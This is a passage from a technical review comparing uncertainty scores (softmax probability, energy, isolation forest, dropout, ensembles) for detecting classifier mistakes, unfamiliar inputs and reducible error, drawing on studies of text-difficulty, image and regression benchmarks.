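The most direct comparison is Khallaf and Sharoff's 2026 study of simple and complex sentences. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a language model small by today's standards, on texts graded for difficulty, with between 965 and 1,744 texts in each of five languages. Levels up to B1 on the European scale for language learners counted as simple, and levels C1 and C2 as complex. They trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this five times, and the classifier's accuracy averaged 81.8%.

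They applied ten scores to this classifier. MSP and entropy need a single pass through the network. Four scores use 20 passes with Monte Carlo dropout: the MSP and the entropy of the averaged probabilities, the variance of the probabilities, and the mutual information. Mahalanobis distance, the isolation forest and the local outlier factor (LOF) use the embeddings, and the tenth score combines the ranks from two others. With two classes, entropy ranks inputs in the same order as MSP, with or without dropout, so the ten scores give only eight different rankings.

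These are the AUROCs of five of them in three of the languages:

| Score | Arabic | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus MSP | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One minus MSP, averaged over dropout passes | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information from dropout | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| LOF | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The isolation forest reached 0.67 in Hindi and 0.74 in Russian, where MSP reached 0.65. Mahalanobis distance was often close, with 0.67 in Arabic, 0.72 in English and 0.75 in Russian. LOF was not much better than guessing. Dropout didn't help here either, although it takes 20 passes.

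The test sets were small, with about 200 to 350 texts and roughly 40 mistakes in each fold. In Arabic, the forest was significantly better than every other score, but in English only LOF was significantly worse than the best. Khallaf and Sharoff call the forest unstable. Its AUROC varied about as much between folds as MSP's did, so the instability is easier to see in what happens when the classifier abstains. This table gives the gain in macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) from rejecting the 5% most doubtful predictions, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over the five folds:

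| Language | Rejecting by MSP | Rejecting by isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.51 ± 0.49 | 1.53 ± 1.21 |
| French | 2.07 ± 0.91 | 1.67 ± 1.34 |
| Russian | 1.73 ± 0.75 | 1.29 ± 1.25 |

The forest's large lead in AUROC brings no extra gain at 5% rejection, which depends only on the 10 to 13 most doubtful texts in a fold. The most extreme outliers may just be oddly written, and no harder to classify than texts on which the network is evenly split between classes.

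The risk-coverage results are ambiguous. Khallaf and Sharoff list the areas as risks, where lower is better, which would make the forest's 0.72 in Arabic the best result. But a random order would give an area equal to the error rate, about 0.2. Values between 0.72 and 0.88 look more like accuracies, where higher is better, which would make the forest's the worst. The forest ranks first on the normalised version of the metric, as it does on AUROC.

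The paper's main reported gain came from rejecting the 10% of predictions with the lowest MSP, which raised the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.85. If every rejected prediction had been wrong, accuracy would have risen from 82% to 91%, so MSP achieved very roughly half of the possible gain. Khallaf and Sharoff write that rejecting 1% of predictions, using the best score for each language, captures 58% of errors. The 58% must be the share of rejected predictions that were wrong, because 1% of predictions can include at most 5% or 6% of the errors.

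MSP also adds almost no computation, since the classifier computes its softmax probabilities anyway. Computing them took about 1.6 seconds per fold, compared with 1.3 seconds for LOF and the isolation forest, 5.8 for Mahalanobis distance and 21.1 for the dropout scores. The three embedding scores also need access to the training set, which a developer who downloads a finished model may not have.

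### The same scores on unfamiliar texts

Khallaf and Sharoff then tested the same classifier on two other sources. The first was a set of encyclopedia texts, in which articles from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, were labeled simple and the matching Wikipedia articles complex. The second was a small set of Spanish news texts with simplified versions. The classifier had seen no Catalan or Spanish during fine-tuning. Its F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.68 on the encyclopedia texts and 0.67 on the news texts.

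Here is the change in F1, in percentage points, after rejecting the 15% most doubtful predictions:

| Test set | MSP | Dropout-averaged MSP | Mahalanobis distance | LOF | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan encyclopedias | −0.13 | 2.61 | 1.04 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| English encyclopedias | 2.56 | 4.64 | 1.05 | −0.52 | −0.53 |
| French encyclopedias | 2.15 | 2.85 | 1.33 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
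| Spanish encyclopedias | 2.64 | 2.98 | 2.45 | 2.48 | 2.08 |
| Spanish news | −0.16 | 2.78 | −3.13 | −2.78 | −0.32 |

Averaging over dropout passes beats plain MSP on every test set, most clearly in Catalan. Although the isolation forest had the highest AUROC on familiar Arabic and French texts, it makes the results slightly worse on three of the five test sets. A negative number means that the classifier did better on the texts it rejected than on those it kept, so users would have been better off without the score.

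The English and French rows deserve the most weight because their test sets have more than 57,000 and 82,000 texts. The Spanish news set has only 334, and its gains vary by several points between folds. LOF had one clear success on the Spanish encyclopedias, where it was the best score for rejecting the first 5%, with a gain of 1.70 points against 0.89 for MSP.

Some of the "mistakes" in the encyclopedia tests may not be mistakes, because the label records which encyclopedia a text came from, and Wikipedia contains plenty of simple sentences. No score could find all such errors, so the small gains are partly due to the labels.

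### Image classifiers

In a study that first appeared in November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared about twenty scores on images. They trained a small convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer. They did this separately for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into broader ones, and Tiny ImageNet. They also used three training methods, each of which gives the network an extra confidence output. For every combination, they tested how well the scores separated wrong predictions from right ones on familiar images, and how well they separated OOD images from correctly classified familiar ones.

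They compared the scores using the Friedman and Conover tests described earlier. The main results list only the best group of scores, within which the differences were not statistically significant.

Their worked example uses six scores on CIFAR-10, with three training methods and five runs of each. The task is finding mistakes:

| Score | Average rank |
|---|---|
| GEN, a generalized entropy | 1.67 |
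| The learned confidence output | 2.20 |
| MSP | 3.07 |
| CTM, similarity to a class's typical features | 3.93 |
| fDBD, distance from the decision boundaries | 4.60 |
| Energy | 5.53 |

The Friedman statistic is 46.2, far above the 5% threshold of 11.1 for six methods. GEN and the learned confidence form the top group. MSP is in the second group with CTM, even though the tests showed no significant difference between MSP and the learned confidence. The gaps can be small, as in one run where the AUGRC was 4.62 thousandths for GEN, 4.74 for MSP and 5.81 for energy.

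GEN uses all the largest softmax probabilities, not only the top one:

$$\text{GEN}(x) = \sum_k p_k^{\gamma}(1-p_k)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and the sum runs over a fixed number of the most probable classes. Take $\gamma = 0.5$ and two predictions with a top probability of 0.9. If a single other class has the remaining 0.1, GEN is 0.6. If ten classes share it equally, GEN is about 1.3, so the second prediction counts as more doubtful, although MSP ranks the two equally.

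Scores based on probabilities, such as GEN and MSP, were best at finding mistakes for both kinds of network and across the datasets. The ranking was different for detecting OOD images. For the convolutional network, energy and the largest logit did well on OOD images close to the training data. Geometric scores such as CTM and fDBD did best as the images became less similar to that data and the number of classes grew. NNGuide, which multiplies the energy by a measure of similarity to the nearest training images, was also often in the top group.

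For the vision transformer, the best OOD detectors were GradNorm and a reconstruction error. GradNorm measures the size of the gradient for the last layer's weights when the target gives every class the same probability. The reconstruction error measures how poorly a compact model of the training features reproduces a new image's features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between the transformer and the convolutional network to how tightly each groups its features. In the convolutional network, images of a class cluster around a point that nearly matches the class's weights in the final layer, so closeness to that point helps distinguish familiar images from OOD ones. The fine-tuned transformer keeps more of the structure from its pretraining, and the average features of each class match the class's weights poorly.

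The geometric scores are weak at finding mistakes. A dog that the network takes for a cat may land close to the typical cat, so CTM scores it as normal. fDBD can also miss mistakes, even though they tend to be near a decision boundary, because it averages the distances to the boundaries with all the other classes. A near-tie with one class out of nine therefore changes the score only a little.

### What earlier experiments had found

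Earlier work had shown the same split between the tasks. In the 2022 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, no method from the literature beat the softmax scores across a realistic range of failures. The benchmark used six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples, and tested the methods on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen subclasses and entirely new classes.

Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer was then a leading OOD detector. On ordinary test images, it had a higher (worse) AURC than MSP for all six datasets. These are the values for CIFAR-100, in thousandths:

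| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen subclasses of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Mahalanobis distance ranks mistakes best only when the test data includes new classes, and not always then. It falls furthest behind MSP on unseen subclasses, where the images are unfamiliar but the classifier can still label many of them correctly.

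Zhu and colleagues tested energy on both tasks in 2024. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were:

| Network | MSP, wrong against right | Energy, wrong against right | MSP, OOD against ID | Energy, OOD against ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 0.849 | 0.768 | 0.742 | 0.764 |
| WideResNet | 0.885 | 0.851 | 0.780 | 0.799 |
| DenseNet | 0.862 | 0.780 | 0.768 | 0.809 |

Switching from MSP to energy improved detection of new classes by two to four points but worsened detection of mistakes by three to eight. This drop is consistent with the earlier observation that energy scores an input as familiar when two high logits are nearly tied. ODIN was even worse at detecting the ResNet's mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.69. Zhu and colleagues found similar drops on ImageNet.

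Some calibration methods also made the ranking worse. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC for detecting a ResNet's mistakes on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.814. It reduced the confidence of correct predictions, bringing it closer to that of wrong ones.

They kept MSP and changed the training. They noticed that late in training a network's accuracy kept rising while its AUROC for mistakes fell. So they looked for weights that can shift slightly without much increase in the loss, partly by averaging the weights from different stages of training. This raised the ResNet's AUROC for mistakes from 0.901 to 0.941 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.849 to 0.874 on CIFAR-100. But it made the DenseNet's MSP worse at detecting new classes on CIFAR-100, lowering the AUROC from 0.768 to 0.713.

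Later work confirms the result for energy, which came last of the six scores in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's CIFAR-10 example. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* tests classifiers that recognise human actions from video combined with optical flow, a record of motion between frames. MSP's AUROC for mistakes was 3 to 7 points higher than energy's on three of the four datasets, and the two were level on the fourth. The older finding about feature-based scores is less certain, since the isolation forest and Mahalanobis distance did well on the familiar texts in Khallaf and Sharoff's work.

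### Dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout's advantage on unfamiliar texts doesn't extend to every network. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, averaging MSP over 50 dropout passes improved the AURC of convolutional networks on all six ordinary test sets, and lowered it from 93.0 to 81.4 thousandths on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With the vision transformer, however, the AURC on those images rose from 9.8 to 18.2, and on tissue samples from unseen subclasses it rose from 62.5 to 304. Part of the rise may come from extra mistakes rather than worse ranking.

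Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the value of dropout depended on the number of classes. For mistakes on familiar images, dropout worsened the best AUGRC from 3.9 to 4.5 thousandths on CIFAR-10, but improved it from 97.1 to 91.4 thousandths on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each figure is the best of many combinations of score and training method, so small differences are unreliable.

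Among the dropout measures, disagreement between passes was rarely the best for finding mistakes. The averaged MSP beat mutual information, which measures that disagreement, on all six ordinary test sets for Jaeger and colleagues' convolutional networks, and in Arabic, English and French in Khallaf and Sharoff's study. This makes sense because many mistakes come from ambiguous inputs, on which every pass splits the probability between classes in much the same way.

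None of these results is evidence about deep ensembles, whose members train separately. The five studies contain only one figure for a true deep ensemble, which Zhu and colleagues copied from another paper. That ensemble had an AUROC of 0.922 for mistakes on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 networks, compared with 0.912 for MSP from a single network and 0.907 for Monte Carlo dropout. The last two figures come from a third paper, so the ensemble's one-point lead over MSP is weak evidence that it ranks mistakes better.

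None of the five studies tests energy, an isolation forest, LOF and a true deep ensemble on the same classifier. Khallaf and Sharoff test the two outlier detectors but neither energy nor a deep ensemble, and the image studies don't test an isolation forest or LOF. Comparing each method with MSP doesn't fill this gap, because the forest's lead over MSP comes from a two-class text task, while energy's deficit against MSP comes mostly from image tasks with ten or more classes.

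### When do outliers and mistakes coincide?

An isolation forest measures only how isolated an input is, so its score can be the best for ranking one classifier's mistakes and useless for another's. It works if the mistakes cluster in sparse regions of the data, and fails if they cluster along a boundary where the data are dense.

The example with two normal classes shows both cases. Score each input by how rare it is, with the lowest density ranked as most doubtful, and compare this with the true probability of error. Then move the class means closer together:

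| Class means | Error rate | AUROC of rarity | AUROC of error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 2.3% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| −1 and 1 | 15.9% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With the means at −2 and 2, few inputs lie between the classes, and most mistakes are among those few. Ranking by rarity therefore finds mistakes well, though it also flags inputs at the far ends, which are rarely misclassified. With the means at −1 and 1, the two classes merge into a single hump that peaks exactly at the boundary. The most common inputs are then the most doubtful ones, so rarity ranks the mistakes in nearly the worst possible order. The score's formula and the shape of each class are the same in both rows.

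For a detector that only splits inputs into a sparse and a dense region, the condition is simple:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(m - c\right)$$

where $m$ is the share of all mistakes that fall in the sparse region and $c$ is the share of all correct predictions that do. If the sparse region has 30% of the mistakes and 10% of the correct predictions, the AUROC is 0.60. It exceeds 0.5 only when the error rate in the sparse region is above average.

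The text classifier may have met this condition. Khallaf and Sharoff examined the mistakes that their scores ranked as most uncertain and found unusual vocabulary, long sentences with many clauses or punctuation marks, and subjects or genres missing from the training set. With only a few thousand training texts, such cases are rare and easy to get wrong, and the classifier may be confident about them, in which case MSP misses them. But Khallaf and Sharoff looked only at mistakes the scores had already flagged, so this doesn't show that most mistakes were of this kind.

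The Catalan texts are all in a language absent from fine-tuning, so their distance from the training data may mostly reflect language and source, which no longer separate hard texts from easy ones. Dropout averaging doesn't depend on distance and can still pick out texts near the decision boundary.

CIFAR images probably resemble the case in the second row of the table. Cats and dogs are both common in CIFAR-10, so a picture with features of both isn't necessarily isolated.

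None of these studies measured error rates separately in sparse and dense regions, so this explanation is plausible but untested. A developer can check it on labelled validation data by sorting inputs by outlier score and comparing the error rate in the most isolated tenth with the average. If the error rate in that tenth is no higher, rejecting it will not remove more mistakes than rejecting the same number of inputs at random.

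## Do good detectors of unfamiliar inputs also find reducible error?

On the evidence so far, good detectors of unfamiliar inputs are mostly not better at finding reducible error. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of fourteen uncertainty methods by OOD detection is almost unrelated to their ranking by how well they find regret.

### Why one label per image is not enough

Suppose a network gives two photographs a probability of 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for cat, and the test set labels both as dogs. The log loss is 0.92 for each. Fifty people then label both photographs. On the first, thirty say cat and twenty say dog, so the network's probabilities match theirs and its regret is zero. On the second, all fifty say dog, so the whole 0.92 is regret. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a single label, so they need either repeated human labels or synthetic data whose true probabilities they have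 set.

Vote shares are estimates, but with fifty votes the sampling error is small. If two classes are plausible, this error adds about 0.01 on average to the measured log-loss regret, whereas with ten votes it would add about 0.05. For comparison, one of the CIFAR-10 networks discussed below has a mean regret of 0.34.

A more serious worry is that annotators' votes may be wrong about what a picture shows. If most annotators mistake a small deer for a dog, a network that correctly predicts deer gets a high regret. Synthetic data avoid this problem, but the network then has to learn artificial functions.

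### Fourteen methods on the same networks

Paplhám and colleagues used three sources of repeated labels. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels per image. DCIC is a suite of eight datasets on subjects such as microscopy, plankton and tree species, with several labels per image. APPA-REAL, where the task is to predict age, has several people's guesses at the age of each face.

The fourteen methods (fifteen on DCIC) include deep ensembles, ensembles that share weights to reduce computation, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace approximations and several single networks with built-in uncertainty estimates. Each method ranked the inputs by its own estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which for a deep ensemble is mutual information. The benchmark does not include energy scores, isolation forests or local outlier factors.

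For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images came from CIFAR-100 and the far-OOD images from datasets of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. For each DCIC dataset, images from the other DCIC datasets served as OOD data. For the faces, the near-OOD set was drawings, dolls and animals that a face detector had picked out.

The normalised area under a coverage curve, with average regret in place of the error rate, measures how well a method finds regret. As before, 0 is the ideal order and 1 is the average for a random order. For the four earlier photographs, with regrets of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, swapping the two with the highest regret gives 0.08. Ranking the worst photograph as the safest, with the others still in the ideal order, gives 1.40, because its regret is then in every average from the first acceptance onwards.

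These are the Spearman correlations between rankings of the methods, under the log loss for the classifiers and the absolute loss for the ages:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD detection and regret | 0.18 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Far-OOD detection and regret | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Selective prediction and regret | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret, two training seeds | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

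The DCIC medians exclude three of the eight datasets because their regret rankings did not correlate significantly between two seeds. Near- and far-OOD detection rankings agree at 0.92 on CIFAR-10H, so the OOD rankings are not just noise.

Correlations over fourteen methods are imprecise. If we treat the methods as a random sample, the 95% interval for the correlation between OOD detection and regret (0.18) runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.65, and the interval for selective prediction and regret (0.96) runs from about 0.87 to 0.99. The CIFAR-10H result therefore shows that OOD detection rankings predict regret much less well than selective prediction rankings on the same networks, but it doesn't rule out a relationship between OOD detection and regret.

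Even the small positive correlations on CIFAR-10H depend on one method, NatPN, a single network that estimates the density of its features. NatPN came last in all of these rankings, with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.26 and a normalised regret area of 1.86. Without it, the correlations fall to −0.03 for near OOD and −0.20 for far OOD.

The higher correlations with regret on APPA-REAL also depend on the training labels. Those networks learned from the full spread of people's guesses. When Paplhám and colleagues trained them on the median guess alone, the correlations dropped from 0.64 and 0.47 to 0.17 and 0.02.

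### Where deep ensembles place

Deep ensembles had the best near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10H, with an AUROC of 0.902, but were only eighth at finding regret. SWAG, which samples networks around the weights visited late in training, was eleventh and twelfth at near- and far-OOD detection and second at finding regret. One might conclude that ensembles are detectors by nature, but the other datasets don't support this:

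| Task | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median place | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD detection | 1 | not tested | 9 |
| Far-OOD detection | 2 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Selective prediction | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Regret | 8 | 3 | 11 |

On the DCIC datasets, ensembles were better at regret than at detection, and on the faces they did poorly at both.

On DCIC, the contrast between detecting OOD inputs and ranking images by regret was most striking for DDU, a single network that gives an image a higher score when its features have lower density. DDU is the method in this benchmark most similar to the feature-based detectors discussed earlier. It had the highest average AUROC for OOD detection, 0.921, but its average normalised regret area was 0.949, hardly better than a random order. On the MiceBone dataset, it was the best detector and the worst method for regret, with an area of 1.18. This would make sense if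 the images with high regret lay in dense regions, like the mistakes near the boundary between two overlapping classes. On CIFAR-10H, however, DDU came fifth for regret under the log loss and first when only the predicted label counts, so how well feature density finds reducible error evidently depends on the dataset.

### Each method ranks its own regret

These methods don't share a predictor, so each one ranks a different set of errors. The evidential network, a single network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities, had the best normalised regret area on CIFAR-10H, 0.153. It also had the worst area before normalisation, 0.81, because its probabilities were so inaccurate. The deep ensemble's raw area was 0.14, the third lowest. Someone choosing a whole system would prefer the ensemble, although the evidential network is better at identifying where its own probabilities are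 wrong. Using the raw area doesn't make OOD detection a good proxy for finding reducible error either, because the methods' ranking on OOD detection correlates with raw area at only 0.14 for near OOD and 0.10 for far OOD.

The regret ranking depends a good deal on the loss. The evidential network falls from first place under the log loss to thirteenth under the Brier loss, and the two rankings correlate at 0.42. Under the zero-one loss, which counts only the predicted label, regret correlates more strongly with near-OOD detection, at 0.53. With fourteen methods, that is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero.

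The appendix tables also contain an awkward result for epistemic estimates. Each method provides an aleatoric estimate as well, which is supposed to measure noise. On CIFAR-10H under the log loss, the aleatoric estimate ordered the regret better than the epistemic one for thirteen of the fourteen methods. Here are the normalised regret areas of the deep ensemble, where lower is better:

| Loss | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate | Total |
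|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Brier | 0.163 | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| Zero-one | 0.347 | 0.072 | 0.066 |

In the bottom row, the total is one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the averaged prediction. Ranking images by this score recovered nearly all of the label regret, while ranking them by disagreement between the ensemble members recovered far less. The zero-one measure of disagreement leaves most images tied at zero. The aleatoric estimate has no such ties, and it works as a measure of regret here because the network's probabilities are least accurate on the noisy images.

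### Why regret and ordinary risk agree on CIFAR-10H

Selective prediction and the regret task have different optimal rules, but they rank the methods alike on CIFAR-10H because of how the networks learned.

The training images had one label each, which pushes a network towards near-certain predictions even when people would disagree. Consider its log loss on a clear photograph and on one where 60% of people say cat and 40% say dog:

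| Photograph and training | Probability of cat | Aleatoric part | Regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, one label per image | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ambiguous, one label per image | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.85 |
| Ambiguous, trained on vote shares | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

When a network is trained on one label per image, the ambiguous photograph has both the larger total loss and the larger regret. Training on vote shares instead can remove the regret and leave the noise. The real CIFAR-10 networks are in the first situation. Regret makes up 69% of their total loss and has a correlation of 0.99 with it across the test images (both figures are medians over the methods). Any score that ranks the images well by total loss must therefore also rank them well by regret, and vice versa.

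Treeversity#6, a DCIC dataset of tree photographs, shows what happens otherwise. Paplhám and colleagues trained its networks both ways:

| Treeversity#6 | One label per image | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Regret as a share of the loss | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Correlation of total loss and regret, over images | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Correlation of the two rankings of methods | 0.98 | 0.25 |

With vote shares, PostNet ranked first at selective prediction and eleventh at finding regret, while an ensemble with shared weights ranked seventh and first. Instability can't explain the low agreement between the two rankings, because regret rankings from two seeds still correlated at 0.82. The 0.96 on CIFAR-10H therefore applies to confident networks on ambiguous pictures, and it might not hold with better-trained probabilities.

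Whether error counts as reducible also depends on whether we can improve the labels or only add more data. On DCIC, the single training label was the majority vote. A network that learned those labels perfectly would be certain about every image, so its regret on the ambiguous ones could be reduced with better labels but not with more images labelled the same way. On CIFAR-10, however, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 labelled images reduced mean log-loss regret from 2.19 to 0.59.

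Active learning, another common test of epistemic uncertainty, is no better than out-of-distribution detection as a substitute for measuring regret. Its ranking of methods correlated with the regret ranking at 0.18 on CIFAR-10H and about −0.06 on DCIC. In 79 of 81 comparisons on DCIC, standard scores from the same network chose more useful images to label than the true regret did. High regret on one image doesn't mean that labelling it will improve predictions on others.

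These results come from one network architecture per dataset and three seeds, or five for the faces. Results mostly agree across seeds, so the bigger limitation is testing only one architecture per dataset. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* gives reason for caution. In 2024 it ran its thirteen tests on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a different network for each, and the two rankings of methods correlated at 0.5 or less on nine of the tests.

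### A benchmark where the truth is known

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real data tables and replaced the targets with the output of random functions plus noise, instead of using human votes. Since they know how they drew the functions, they can work out which ones remain plausible given the training data. All their tests are regression problems, in which the model predicts a number.

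Their target differs from regret, too. Regret compares a prediction with the one true answer. Posterior risk averages the loss over every answer that is still plausible. Under the squared loss, its reducible part is

$$\text{excess risk}(x) = \text{Var}[f(x)] + \left(\hat y(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\right)^2$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the model's prediction and $f(x)$ ranges over the plausible answers. Suppose 2 and 6 are equally plausible at some input, and the model predicts 6. The variance is 4 and the squared gap from the mean is 4, so the excess risk is 8. If the truth happens to be 6, the regret is zero. Wizgall and colleagues argue that a learner shouldn't get credit for such luck, since nothing in its data could have told it that 6 was right. This is a sensible standard for an honest estimate of one's own ignorance. For counting the avoidable loss that a deployed model causes, regret is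 the more direct measure.

They tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, repeating each task with ten seeds. The tasks combined the 13 tables with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two patterns of training data. The Spearman correlation between a method's epistemic estimates and the true excess risk ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, which model a distribution over functions, did best. One of them, SNGP-Het, puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network that is constrained to keep distant inputs apart.

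Every method tracked the variance term more closely than the full excess risk. The methods detect when the data are consistent with several answers, but not when their own prediction is away from the centre of those answers. They only weakly tracked plain regret, which is measured against the single true function.

One of the three function families is a Gaussian process, and methods did somewhat better when the true function came from a family like their own. But the best and worst methods were the same for all three families, so this advantage doesn't explain the result.

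### Red wine, white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether OOD detection could have replaced their benchmark. They trained the models on chemical measurements of white wines, then used each epistemic estimate to separate red wines from held-out white wines. They compared the resulting ranking of methods with the main ranking using Kendall's $W$. For two rankings, $W$ equals $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, so a $W$ of 0.5 means no association.

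| | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the main ranking, $W$ | 0.89 | 0.49 to 0.64 |
| The same as a Spearman correlation | 0.78 | −0.02 to 0.28 |
| AUROC of Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| AUROC of SNGP-Het | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| AUROC of a neural ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |

On all wines, good detectors were also good at estimating excess risk. Red wines lie far from white ones, so any estimate that grows with distance from the training data succeeds. When Wizgall and colleagues matched the red and white wines for distance, this relationship disappeared. Ensembles became the best detectors, though they had tracked the true uncertainty among white wines much less closely than SNGP-Het. The matched red and white wines still differed, since a classifier trained on both colours separated them with an AUROC of 0.95.

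This may help explain why agreement between OOD detection and regret varies so much across image datasets. When unfamiliar inputs are far from the training data and errors grow with distance, the ranking of methods by OOD detection can predict their ranking by regret, but it may not when the inputs differ only in unusual combinations of features. The wine test used one pair of datasets and a regression task, so it can't establish that the same happens with photographs.

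### Should the two estimates be correlated?

The 2024 benchmark had already found that different estimators suit different tasks, though it didn't measure regret. It covered nineteen methods, eighteen of them on ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance was the best at detecting corrupted photographs, but it was useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones, and its scores were unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed. It was also the only method tuned on those corruptions, and its lead disappeared when they were made stronger. Most of the other methods were within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network at detecting wrong predictions.

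Hofman and colleagues later reached a similar view of the formulas applied to an ensemble's outputs. They favoured mutual information for OOD detection, but for selective prediction they recommended the total uncertainty derived from the loss the user wants to reduce.

The more disputed finding of *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* concerns the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that provide both. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* considers this a failure, since estimates that rise and fall together can hardly measure separate things. It expects some correlation because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, but puts that natural level at 0.45 at most, by comparing human disagreement with the networks' epistemic estimates.

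Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can be strongly correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric part and the true regret correlate at 0.87 under the log loss, while the deep ensemble's two estimates correlate at only 0.77. So a high correlation between a method's estimates does not by itself show that the method has failed.

The reply is right about the inference, but it doesn't show that the methods tested on ImageNet find reducible error. The 0.87 comes from networks trained on single labels and falls to 0.22 when only the predicted label counts. With networks trained on vote shares, the DCIC values range from −0.16 to 0.62. None of these studies measured true regret on ImageNet. The 0.45 doesn't measure it either, because it relies on the estimates whose quality is in question.

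Wizgall and colleagues ran a cleaner test on known functions, where they could subtract the true correlation between the two uncertainties from the estimated one. When the epistemic target was the variance of the plausible answers, the true correlation averaged 0.42, and the estimated correlation exceeded the true one by at most 0.15 for all but one of the listed methods. When the target was the full excess risk, the estimated correlation was too high for every listed method, by 0.09 to 0.71. Low excess correlation did not guarantee accuracy, because two estimates can be as independent as they should be and still both be wrong.

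Paplhám and colleagues tested whether having estimates of both noise and regret leads to better decisions. For each method, they searched for the best weighted sum of the two estimates, even choosing the weights on the test images, and measured how far it fell short of the best possible trade-offs between coverage, risk and regret. On Pig and Treeversity#6, where total loss and regret clearly differ and separate estimates would be most useful, the sum reduced the shortfall by only 4% and 9% compared with the best single estimate (medians over the methods). The remaining shortfalls were 0.40 and 0.28, on a scale where a random order scores 1.

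## Can one score do both jobs, or are two needed?

When a stream mixes ID and OOD inputs, a system that can abstain should reject both the OOD inputs and the ID inputs it would misclassify. A single score can do this if it combines information about the label with information about how familiar the input is. Two scores are needed when the system must handle the two kinds of failure differently, for example by sending them to different people.

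### Better detectors that reject worse

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and counted both misclassified ID images and OOD images as failures. Confusing these two groups does no harm because the system should reject both, but confusing misclassified ID images with correctly classified ones does.

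These are the AUROCs for each kind of failure against correctly classified ID images. The OOD column averages nine datasets.

| Score | ID mistakes | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Entropy | 0.901 | 0.918 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 |

Energy's AUROC is one point higher than MSP's on OOD images but eight points lower on ID mistakes. For a mixed stream, the AUROC over all failures is the average of the two columns, weighted by each kind's share of the failures. The networks misclassified 19% of ID images, so energy would beat MSP only if more than about 60% of the stream were OOD.

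That crossover depends on the OOD data. When Xia and Bouganis varied the mix, energy and ViM beat MSP on streams with many far-OOD images, such as textures and noise, but never on streams with OOD images close to the known classes. On iNaturalist, energy was no better than MSP at separating OOD images from correct predictions. It beat MSP in the ordinary OOD test only because it scored misclassified ID images as more familiar, which is a disadvantage in a mixed stream.

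### Adjusting the softmax score

SIRC, the method that Xia and Bouganis propose, starts from a softmax score and increases it when an input's features are unusual:

$$s(x) = (1-\text{MSP}(x))\left(1 + e^{\,v(x)-3}\right)$$

Here $v(x)$ is how many standard deviations a feature score is from its ID average, with positive values in the direction of unfamiliar inputs. One feature score is the residual, the size of the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data. Another is the sum of the features' absolute values, which tends to be smaller for OOD images. Setting up SIRC requires only ID data.

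For an average ID image, $v$ is 0 and the second factor is 1.05, so SIRC ranks typical images almost as MSP does. The factor rises to 2 at $v=3$ and 21 at $v=6$. An image with an MSP of 0.99 and a $v$ of 6 therefore scores 0.21, the same as an image with an MSP of 0.80 and a $v$ of 0.

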